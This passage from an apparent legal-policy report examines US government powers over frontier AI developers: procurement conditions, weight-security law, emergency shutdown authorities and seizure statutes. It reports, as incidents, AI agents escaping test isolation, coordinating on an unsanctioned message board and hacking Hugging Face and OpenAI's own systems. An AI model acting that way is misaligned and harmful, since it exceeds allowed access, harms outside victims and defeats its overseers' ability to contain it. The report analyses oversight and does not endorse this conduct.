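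Federal loans for power plants are even further removed from AI models. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. The department can set terms for Constellation, but Microsoft is only the customer. To bind Microsoft, officials would have had to make the loan conditional on Microsoft's consent to the terms.

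The government has more direct leverage over companies that build on federal land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for frontier data centers, with terms covering security and the evaluation of models developed there. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 but still supported building data centers on federal land. The Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

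A lease of federal land can last for decades and covers the building where training takes place, so its terms could include inspections, secure storage for weights and a test before each release. The government clearly has the authority to set security terms for its own property. Its leverage depends on whether the site offers something that private land does not, such as a quick connection to a large power supply, because a developer with a suitable private site can decline the lease.

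### What a developer loses by refusing

Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department allowed payments of up to $200 million over two years. When it announced a funding round in February 2026, the company put its annualized revenue at $14 billion. If the department had spent the full amount evenly, the agreement would have brought in less than 1% of that:

$200 million ÷ 2 = $100 million a year

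$100 million ÷ $14 billion = 0.7%

This leaves out Anthropic's revenue from other federal work and from sales through contractors, but it shows why losing one large military contract would not force a company of that size to change its product.

Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

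Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, assuming that the ban on all dealings with defense contractors would stand. Government lawyers pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave those reports little weight because it had already blocked the measures when the growth occurred. Still, the growth suggests that a developer can survive a dispute with the Pentagon if a court acts quickly.

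### When a voluntary framework stops being voluntary

Tillipman argues that procurement can make the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 compulsory without any change to the order. An agency could start by giving extra credit to bidders whose models have been through the government's tests. Once most bidders' models have been tested, the agency can make the tests a minimum requirement.

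Other federal standards have developed in a similar way. FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, began as OMB guidance, became practically necessary for selling to agencies, and later became law. Agencies also have reason to rely on central testing, because few can judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves. In March 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center agreed to support the General Services Administration's platform for trying out AI models.

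The requirements can also reach developers that never sign a federal contract. For example, a consulting firm might use a developer's model to build a benefits system for an agency. If the firm must certify that the model has passed certain tests, it will demand proof from the developer, and may choose a competitor if it gets none. The developer could sell a separate version for government work, but making one product that meets the rules is often cheaper. Tillipman gives the example of federal accessibility standards, which companies built into the products they sold to everyone.

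The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges in its inventory that a developer could escape funding conditions by giving up federal money, but Tillipman argues that contractors rarely do. They usually stay and bargain, as they did over Executive Order 14409, when the proposed period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Anthropic is an exception, since it was willing to lose the contract rather than accept the Pentagon's terms.

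Tillipman is probably right about most companies and most conditions. A two-week test is a small burden for a developer compared with losing access to agencies and their contractors. But the argument depends on how much the government demands. A developer that expected to earn $10 billion from a new model would have little reason to withhold it for a $100 million contract.

The inventory suggests closing this gap by forbidding contractors from doing business with developers that reject the conditions, and predicts that courts would allow it. Judge Lin's ruling makes that less certain. Lin was interpreting section 3252, not the Procurement Act, so a clause that covered only the AI used in federal work could still survive. A clause that also restricted what contractors could buy for their private business would look much more like Hegseth's ban.

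## Can the government require developers to protect model weights from theft?

No federal law lets the government set a security standard for every frontier developer's model weights. The government can impose security rules on companies that hold government secrets, and it can prosecute people who steal secrets from a developer. Otherwise, it mostly has to ask developers to protect their weights voluntarily.

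A complete power would have three parts: an agency would write a binding standard, inspect developers to see whether they met it, and require them to report a breach quickly. Without good security, a thief can copy weights fast. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and an intruder sends them out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

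1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

If the developer caps outgoing traffic from those servers at 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives someone time to notice and may lead to its detection. Anthropic adopted such a limit in 2025, but no general law requires one.

The standard would also have to protect training methods. RAND, a research organization, found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who took only the methods could therefore save years of work. Developers have to guard against their own models too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in a security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI wants governments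 to require developers to secure their systems.

Existing law fits the problem badly partly because most federal security rules still apply only to the government's own information, while much of the country's most sensitive technology is now in private companies. During the Cold War, much of such technology was in government laboratories, classified programs and a fairly small group of defense companies, as Feith points out in *New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*.

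### Security rules for contractors

The strictest rules apply to companies that handle classified information. Under the National Industrial Security Program, which began in 1993, these companies need a facility clearance and must use cleared staff for classified work, run a program to detect insider threats, accept government inspections and report any loss of classified information. Anthropic already has a top secret facility clearance.

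That clearance does not bring Anthropic's commercial weights under the program. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The rules therefore protect a copy of Claude on a classified military network, but not the same weights on Anthropic's commercial servers. A president could rewrite the order, but it would still bind mainly the employees and contractors who have agreed to protect government secrets.

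Defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must generally follow security requirements written by NIST and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a certification system to check that they do. But these rules apply to the computers that hold the government's information, so a developer can avoid them by keeping its weights on separate machines.

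Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including protection against theft, and to apply it through its contracts. This is probably the best statutory basis for a weight security standard, but it does not bind developers that do no defense work.

The Department of Homeland Security can also issue binding cybersecurity directives, but only for civilian federal systems. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 instructed the department to use directives or other guidance to speed up the defense of those systems.

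The government's authority over contractors' handling of its information is clear. For the commercial weights of every developer, a binding standard is absent.

### Export law and the laws against theft

Export law makes some disclosures illegal, such as giving weights to a foreign engineer without a license when the deemed-export rules require one. But the regulations don't set security standards for weights stored in the United States, so a developer doesn't violate export law merely by keeping them on a badly protected server. The regulations do give developers a reason to encrypt weights, because sending unclassified software or technology abroad is generally not an export if the company encrypts it end to end and does not intentionally store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. The Commerce Department could also require better security as a condition of a license to send weights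 to a foreign data center.

Criminal law punishes the thief. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and ordinary commercial theft carries up to 10. The threat is serious. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites a former FBI director's warning that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours.

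In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until late 2023. A conviction may deter future theft, but it cannot recover information that a thief has already passed on.

The Act gives companies some reason to protect their information, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer with no safeguards might therefore lose the Act's protection. But measures that satisfy a court may be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

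The main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers hackers who break in from outside. It is less useful against insiders because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate its ban on exceeding authorized access merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. If an engineer with permission to open the weights copied them for a competitor, prosecutors would turn to the Economic Espionage Act.

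### Reporting a breach

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could supply part of the missing duty to report. Once a final rule takes effect, covered companies will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about a major incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Until then, the law does not oblige any developer to report a theft. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and set a new target of May 2026.

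The proposal would have covered weight theft fairly well, and a similar reporting duty is plausible. It would have required most companies above small-business size in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report a substantial loss of confidentiality. A developer might dispute that it belongs to one of those sectors, but it would struggle to argue that the theft of its best model was not a substantial loss.

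The law would do less to improve security after a theft, because agencies generally may not use a company's report to regulate that company. A separate 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies, which now include Anthropic, to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule protects investors but does not set a minimum level of security, and it generally does not cover developers without publicly traded securities.

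### The Invention Secrecy Act

Two statutes let the government impose secrecy on information that private people created. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing the application would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. About 6,000 have been in force in recent years.

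A developer can avoid the system by not filing a patent application. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for explaining how the invention works. Developers have little reason to accept that exchange for weights, which are useful only while nobody else has them. An important training method might be patentable, but a company can keep that as a trade secret too. The Act therefore does not apply to most of what a developer would want to protect, and it does not support a general security standard.

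The government has used the Act against cryptography research. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. His university objected publicly, and officials soon withdrew the order. The NSA later turned to a voluntary system in which cryptographers could send it their papers before publication.

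### When a model can design a nuclear weapon

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has no patent requirement. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who created the data, so lawyers call such data "born secret." In 2001, for example, the Energy Department classified parts of a uranium-enrichment method that the Australian company Silex had developed privately.

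Courts have barely tested the limits of this power. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer said his information came from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

If a model worked out an unpublished design for part of a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data even if the model was trained only on public documents. Anyone who passed the answer on with reason to believe it would help a foreign country could face prison, and the government could ask a court for an injunction.

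The weights are a harder case. The Energy Department could argue that a file from which anyone can extract a bomb design is itself data "concerning" bomb design. The developer could reply that the model is a general tool, and that being able to work out a design does not make it classified data, just as it would not make a physicist classified data. The department's argument would be much stronger if a national laboratory had trained the model on real weapons data.

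If the department won, staff would need clearances to handle the weights, and the developer probably could not keep offering the model to the public in that form. The Act's security regulations mainly cover people who receive the data through government work or a permit, so they may not apply to a developer that created the data by accident. Without cleared experts, the company might not be able to tell whether its model's answers were real secrets or plausible but false.

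The government could plausibly use the Act to control particular answers a model gives, but using it to secure a commercial model's weights would require a strained reading. The Act also wouldn't help with a model whose danger lies in hacking or biology. Cooperation has been easier. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration developed a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

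### Proposals for stronger security

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a working regime needs a capable body in charge, security requirements, a way to check compliance and a means of enforcement. They then described four options for AI:

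| Option | Legal basis | How anyone checks | Level of security, as Mitch and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal standards | A new act of Congress | Inspections, audits and government break-in tests | High |
| Authorization for federal use | White House purchasing policy and procurement rules | Outside assessors and vulnerability scans | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies' consent | Outside auditors and vulnerability scans | Medium to low |
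| Voluntary collaboration | Companies' consent | No common system | Low |

Only the first would cover a dangerous developer that wanted neither federal business nor a certificate. The second could begin under existing law, but Mitch and colleagues expect very strict terms to discourage companies from taking part. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but their order is convincing because protection against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and puts a company that pays for it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

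The Department of Homeland Security's power to regulate security at chemical plants depended on a statute. From 2007, the department could require high-risk plants to meet security standards and could inspect them. It lost both powers when Congress let the program expire in July 2023.

Current policy on AI relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's national security memoranda of June 2026 direct agencies to work with "willing private-sector companies" against foreign theft, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to him. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to developers and the data centers that hold their weights. The NSA would help them detect intruders, but only if they agreed. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends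 strict access controls and programs to detect insider threats, but no official can penalize a company merely for ignoring that advice.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Without Congress, a president can have agencies share intelligence about hackers, test the defenses of developers that invite them in, and put security terms in contracts and leases. Officials could probably also survey how developers guard their weights under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as President Biden's order did. But if an inspector found a serious weakness, section 705 would not let the government order the company to fix it.

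### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA faced a related problem because developers were producing secrets that it badly wanted to protect. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

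They announced no pause in research, and cited an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. If the officials had been able to order and inspect better security, they would have had an alternative to asking the companies to stop.

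The NSA probably could not have ordered a pause. It can set security requirements for national security systems, but it does not regulate private research. The government cannot classify the companies' findings merely because they are dangerous, and the Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if someone filed for a patent. Cryptography has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Export law might restrict sharing some unpublished codebreaking technology with foreign employees, but it would not stop American employees from doing the research.

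The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The first-look rule has better legal prospects because section 705 could plausibly support a defined demand for findings that bear on national defense. Section 705 would not let officials block publication while they read the findings, however. The government could easily require clearances for research it pays for, but it would need a new legal basis to require them for work a company funds itself.

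OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions because it has a strong interest in encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that American ones could not. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A company that decided it could not wait any longer could resume work without violating any law that officials have publicly cited.

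## Can the government stop a training run or shut down a deployed model?

No federal law gives officials a general power to stop a training run or shut down a deployed model. If a company's AI agents were breaking into other people's computers, officials could probably halt them within a day or two, but they would need a judge's approval and evidence of a crime. A dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone would be much harder to stop.

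The government might want to give a developer any of three orders:

- Do not start a training run. The model does not exist yet, so officials can only predict how dangerous it will be.
- Stop a run in progress. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause costs them time and leaves chips idle but does not destroy the work.
- Withdraw a model that people are already using.

The only precedent is for shutting down a deployed model, and it is indirect. An export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Export and consumer laws can apply to a deployed model because it has customers, some of them abroad. A domestic training run has no customers and sends nothing abroad, and no administration has ordered a developer to stop or postpone one.

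### Keeping chips from a developer

Officials might also try to use the allocations power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) to keep chips from a developer. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests two ways to do this. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, which might prevent a training run from starting. It could also order a company that didn't meet those requirements to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, which might interrupt a run.

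Some of the Act's text would support the government. In the statement of policy, Congress told officials to use these powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks. Guidance from the committee that coordinates the powers also mentions cyberattacks and pandemics. If a model could help cause either, keeping chips from its developer arguably promotes the national defense.

But the Act's findings describe diverting materials "from ordinary use to national defense purposes." Sending a developer's chips to the Air Force fits that description, but leaving them idle does not. A licensing scheme for all AI chips would also control a civilian market, which requires the president to make a finding of military need. The president could not truthfully make that finding if the military already had enough chips.

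The Act also bans hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need for their business. The ban might apply to chips in a warehouse, but a developer training a model on its chips is plainly using them for its business.

Using allocations to prevent or stop a training run is therefore legally strained, and a real defense order is safer. The order for 40,000 chips described earlier would have slowed a training run, and an order for all 60,000 of the developer's chips would have stopped it. But the military would need a use for the chips, and the order would be vulnerable in court if emails showed that officials only wanted to stop the model.

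### Closing a data center as a communications facility

Section 606 of the Communications Act gives the president emergency powers over communications. Three parts of it might matter here:

| Part | When the president can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 606(a) | During a war | Give essential messages priority on communications carriers |
| 606(c) | War, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Close radio stations, and devices that emit certain radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles |
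| 606(d) | A state or threat of war involving the United States | Close any facility or station for wire communication |

Section 606(c) is the easiest to trigger, because any declared emergency is enough. Servers emit some radiation in the range the law covers, but it can't be used for navigation from five miles away, as the law requires. Congress added the wording on devices in 1951 to address equipment that might help an enemy navigate. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* mentions a looser reading, under which the law would cover a data center because its AI systems can assist with navigation. That reading is too broad, because it would also cover any building that contained maps and a radio.

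Section 606(d) fits better, because a data center receives requests and sends answers over cables. A presidential order to close the cables would be legally safer than one to close the data center, and it would cut off a model's users. Training inside the building could continue, unless the run was spread over several sites that needed those cables. But the president can use this power only during a war or the threat of one. A dangerous model in California is not a threat of war, so the president would need to point to a foreign enemy.

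Section 606(a) applies only to carriers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a president could abuse it to slow data centers, partly because the law does not define when a war is continuing. Slower connections would not stop a training run, though they would inconvenience a model's users.

President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but no president has used the 1951 wording. Jurist's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), by a telecommunications lawyer, describes the section as rarely if ever invoked. A company that disobeys faces a fine of only $5,000, although its managers could go to prison for a year. All these uses are strained, and the power to halt a run at a single site is close to absent.

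### Cutting off the electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders when demand for electricity suddenly rises or supply runs short. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* says the section allows almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department issued an order covering data centers only one day after PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic, asked for it.

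However, these orders move data centers onto their own backup generators, so the computers keep running. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) lets PJM do this as a last resort before it cuts off customers. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, counted six such authorizations between May and July. The grid operators had not used any of them, though PJM once warned data centers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes.

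The statute lets the secretary require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity, all of which are ways of supplying it. Denying power to one customer because of what its computers are doing would not address a shortage. The government restricted energy use during World War I, when "Heatless Mondays" kept some buildings cold, but *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) traces those restrictions to an agency that grew out of a separate 1917 law giving President Wilson sweeping control over fuel.

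The current administration has already stretched section 202(c). In May 2025, a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to retire, it ordered the utility to keep the plant open, which cost the company more than $100 million within months. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes such orders as legally shaky. Even these orders require someone to produce electricity, so section 202(c) offers no way to stop a dangerous model.

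A provision Congress added in 2015 would be more useful if a model were attacking the grid itself. The president must first identify in writing a grid security emergency, such as an imminent cyberattack that would seriously harm the power system. The energy secretary can then issue orders without notice or a hearing to any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president confirms that the emergency continues.

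A large data center is arguably a user of that infrastructure. If agents running there were trying to shut down substations, the government could plausibly order the building disconnected. The developer might argue that the law requires a "malicious act" and that no human had intended one. If the agents were attacking hospitals instead, the provision would not apply.

### Directives from the cybersecurity agency

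Emergency directives from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) bind only civilian federal agencies. CISA could order the Treasury within hours to disconnect a dangerous model, but it could not order the developer to shut the model down.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centers a critical infrastructure sector under CISA, with federal security standards. The designation alone would not change much, because CISA cannot order companies in the existing sectors to shut down either.

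### Asking a court

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law the agency enforces. It can act against likely injuries as well as past ones. It can also sue a company that gives others the means to deceive consumers, and this might include the developer of a model that criminals foreseeably use for fraud.

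If a popular AI agent started emptying its users' bank accounts and the developer refused to withdraw it, the FTC would have a good case that this was an unfair practice and could plausibly get an injunction. A training run would be harder to stop because it has no customers to injure. The FTC would have to make the strained argument that careless development is itself unfair to the people who might later use the model.

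The FTC has also obtained settlements that made companies delete models. In 2021, the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' photos. The FTC objected to how the company had obtained the data, not to what the models could do. A similar settlement is plausible if a frontier developer trained a model on data it had collected illegally. But such cases can take years, and the FTC couldn't use this approach to delete a very dangerous model trained on lawful data.

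The Justice Department can seek injunctions under some criminal laws. In 2011 it used fraud and wiretapping laws to get a court order against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, which allowed the FBI to send the malicious software a command to stop running. The biological and chemical weapons laws also allow injunctions, but they mainly concern people who knowingly make such weapons or help others do so. A developer whose chatbot might help a terrorist does not fit that description, so the legal case for using these laws to block a release is weak. It would be much stronger if the developer knew that a particular group was using its model to make a weapon and refused to cut it off.

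### If OpenAI had refused to stop

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find material that would help them with the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

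The agents reached the internet on July 8 and ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, according to OpenAI's technical report. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16. OpenAI's staff received an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. They found the link to Hugging Face on July 20.

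OpenAI did stop, but a refusal is plausible. On June 27, after an earlier alert about the same kind of test, its on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. in Washington on Monday, July 20, OpenAI had told the government what its agents had done and refused to stop them. The times below are rough estimates of the earliest each order could have arrived.

| Earliest time | Who decides | Order | Finding needed | Effect on the agents |
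|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | CISA director | Agencies disconnect from affected services | Suspected threat to federal systems | None |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | Commerce secretary | OpenAI needs an export license for the models | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | American staff could keep them running |
| Monday evening | Commerce secretary | OpenAI stops the run under the DPA | Stopping it promotes the national defense | They stop if OpenAI obeys, but the order is strained |
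| Monday evening | Magistrate judge, at the FBI's request | FBI seizes servers | Probable cause that the servers contain evidence of a crime or played a part in one | They stop, if the FBI finds the right servers |
| Tuesday | District judge, at the request of Hugging Face or the Justice Department | OpenAI stops the agents | Likely violation of law and immediate harm | They stop, or OpenAI is in contempt |
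| Weeks later | District judge, at the FTC's request | OpenAI stops the agents | Likely unfair practice | Probably too late |

The energy secretary would have had no basis for an order, because the agents were not attacking the grid. The president could have declared an emergency that evening, but the emergency economic powers law requires a foreign interest, and section 606(d) requires at least a threat of war.

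The two court orders in the middle of the table are the most promising. The main computer-crime law prohibits intentional break-ins and lets victims sue to stop them. Before July 20, OpenAI could have said it did not know what its agents were doing. But a company that knew and left them running would have trouble arguing that it did not intend the result. The courts' power to stop the attack is therefore plausible and close to clear.

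It would depend on the agents having attacked someone other than OpenAI. On July 19 they were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If they had broken into only those systems, and OpenAI had chosen to let them, there would probably have been no crime and no outside victim to sue.

Even a court order might not have stopped everything at once. OpenAI, which was cooperating and knew its own systems, did not stop all training and use of the research model until July 25. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same model family. An FBI team that seized servers at one data center could easily have missed copies at another.

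### A pause by agreement

Developers could agree among themselves to pause, but rivals who agree to slow down can break antitrust law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to coordinate a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

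The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes the same distinction when discussing a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model failed a safety test would pause work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk grows as the commitments become firmer.

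Section 708 of the DPA, one of the few parts that never expire, could remove much of that risk. It works like this:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds a threat to the national defense and consults the industry.
2. The companies and a government sponsor draw up a voluntary agreement.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
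4. The government approves the agreement and monitors the companies as they carry it out.

If a company is then sued or criminally charged under antitrust law for something it did to carry out the agreement, it has a defense.

The government used this process in April 2026 for a group of nuclear fuel companies. The Justice Department published its finding in the Federal Register and says it will monitor the group with the FTC and the Energy Department (Department of Justice, 2026). The companies' agreement is meant to secure a fuel supply, while a pause would hold back a product. But the statute requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defense, and a pause could do that by allowing time to fix a model that can hack power grids. The government could therefore plausibly approve a pause under section 708.

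The Trump administration seems unlikely to use Section 708 to protect a coordinated slowdown. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate one, the administration accused them of trying to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Section 708 also cannot bind a company that refuses to join. If four developers paused and a fifth kept training, the government could use the section to protect the four from lawsuits but not to stop the fifth.

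### Could the president act without a statute?

Suppose AI agents in an American data center were shutting down hospitals, and the company refused to disconnect them. The president's best argument for acting without a statute comes from the *Prize Cases* (1863). The Supreme Court upheld the blockade of southern ports that President Lincoln had ordered before Congress approved it, because a president must resist an attack without waiting for lawmakers. AI agents can do great damage in the time it takes to get a court order. A president could also cite Justice Jackson's view in the steel seizure case that, when Congress has been silent, a president's power may depend on events.

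The argument for inherent power is persuasive while an attack is under way, so an order to cut the building's connection for a few hours is plausible. It is much weaker against a model that might attack someone next year, because officials would have time to go to court or to Congress. Congress has also passed emergency laws on communications, electricity and industry, each with its own conditions. A president who ignored those conditions would be close to Truman's position in the steel case. The argument for using inherent power to ban or stop a training run that is not harming anyone is therefore strained at best.

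### Grades for the three orders

The grades depend heavily on whether the model has started to do harm. This table gives the best available authority in each case:

| Order | Officials only fear harm | The model is already doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start a run | Strained: withhold chips under the DPA | Does not arise, since there is no model yet |
| Stop a run in progress | Strained: DPA order to stop | Plausible: court order against a crime, or a grid security order |
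| Withdraw a deployed model | Strained: worldwide export order | Plausible: FTC injunction |

Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Amodei himself argued that the government should be able to block a model's release if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, is one attempt to provide a shutdown power.

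## Can the government take control of an AI company or its models?

No current law lets the president take over an AI company in peacetime. The government can use a developer's patented inventions and pay afterwards, and it could probably occupy a data center in a declared war. It has also bought shares in chip and mining companies, though its legal authority to do so is doubtful.

People call all of these things nationalization, a word that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says can obscure as much as it clarifies. At least five different acts go by that name:

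| What the government does | What it gets | Closest existing law | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the company's facilities | Temporary use of buildings and machines | Plant-seizure laws | Strained; plausible in a declared war |
| Takes its property | Ownership of chips, weights or shares | None, except for land | Absent |
| Copies its weights | A model it can run itself | None | Absent |
| Uses its inventions without permission | Protection from court orders to stop | 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Clear |
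| Buys its shares | Part ownership, usually without control | Defense Production Act, CHIPS Act | Strained |

### Running a company's facilities

A separate title of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 let the president requisition materials and property, according to the Congressional Research Service. That title expired on June 30, 1953, and Congress formally repealed it in 2009. A president would therefore have trouble finding a power to seize property in the rest of the Act.

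Three older seizure laws are still in force. One of them, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section, 50 U.S.C. 3816, comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948 and does not require a war. It lets the president order "articles or materials" from any company able to produce them, if Congress has authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses the order or fails to fill it properly, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and run it to make what the government needs. For an order above $25 million, the president must first notify the armed services committees and wait until Congress has been in session for 60 more days. This is one of the two laws President Truman could have tried to use in the steel dispute.

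The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly 2538), applies only in war or when war is imminent. It covers plants that make arms or other "necessary supplies for the armed forces," or that could readily be converted to make them. Again, the owner must first have refused an order.

The broadest of the three is 50 U.S.C. 82, which dates from March 1917. In time of war, it lets the president take over any factory for government use, even if the owner has not refused a government order. The law defines a factory to include a building used for "any process." A 1991 executive order lets cabinet secretaries place orders under these laws but leaves the decision to seize a plant with the president.

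Suppose Anthropic had refused a formal order in February 2026 for a version of Claude without its limits on military use. The government would have had several problems under the 1948 law:

- Anthropic mainly sells a service, while the law covers articles and materials. (The DPA, by contrast, expressly covers services.)
- Congress would have to have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces. A special military version might qualify, but the ordinary commercial model would not.
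- An order for $200 million, the maximum value of Anthropic's actual agreement, would have required the 60-day wait.
- The president could seize only a facility belonging to the company that refused, and Anthropic relies heavily on data centers owned by cloud companies.

Using the 1948 law against a developer would therefore require a strained reading of it. The 1917 law would be a better choice in a declared war, because a data center is at least a building in which a process takes place. A developer would reply that the other places listed, such as workshops, engine works and shipyards, all make physical things. Congress last declared war in 1942, and it is unclear whether undeclared fighting would be enough for the law to apply.

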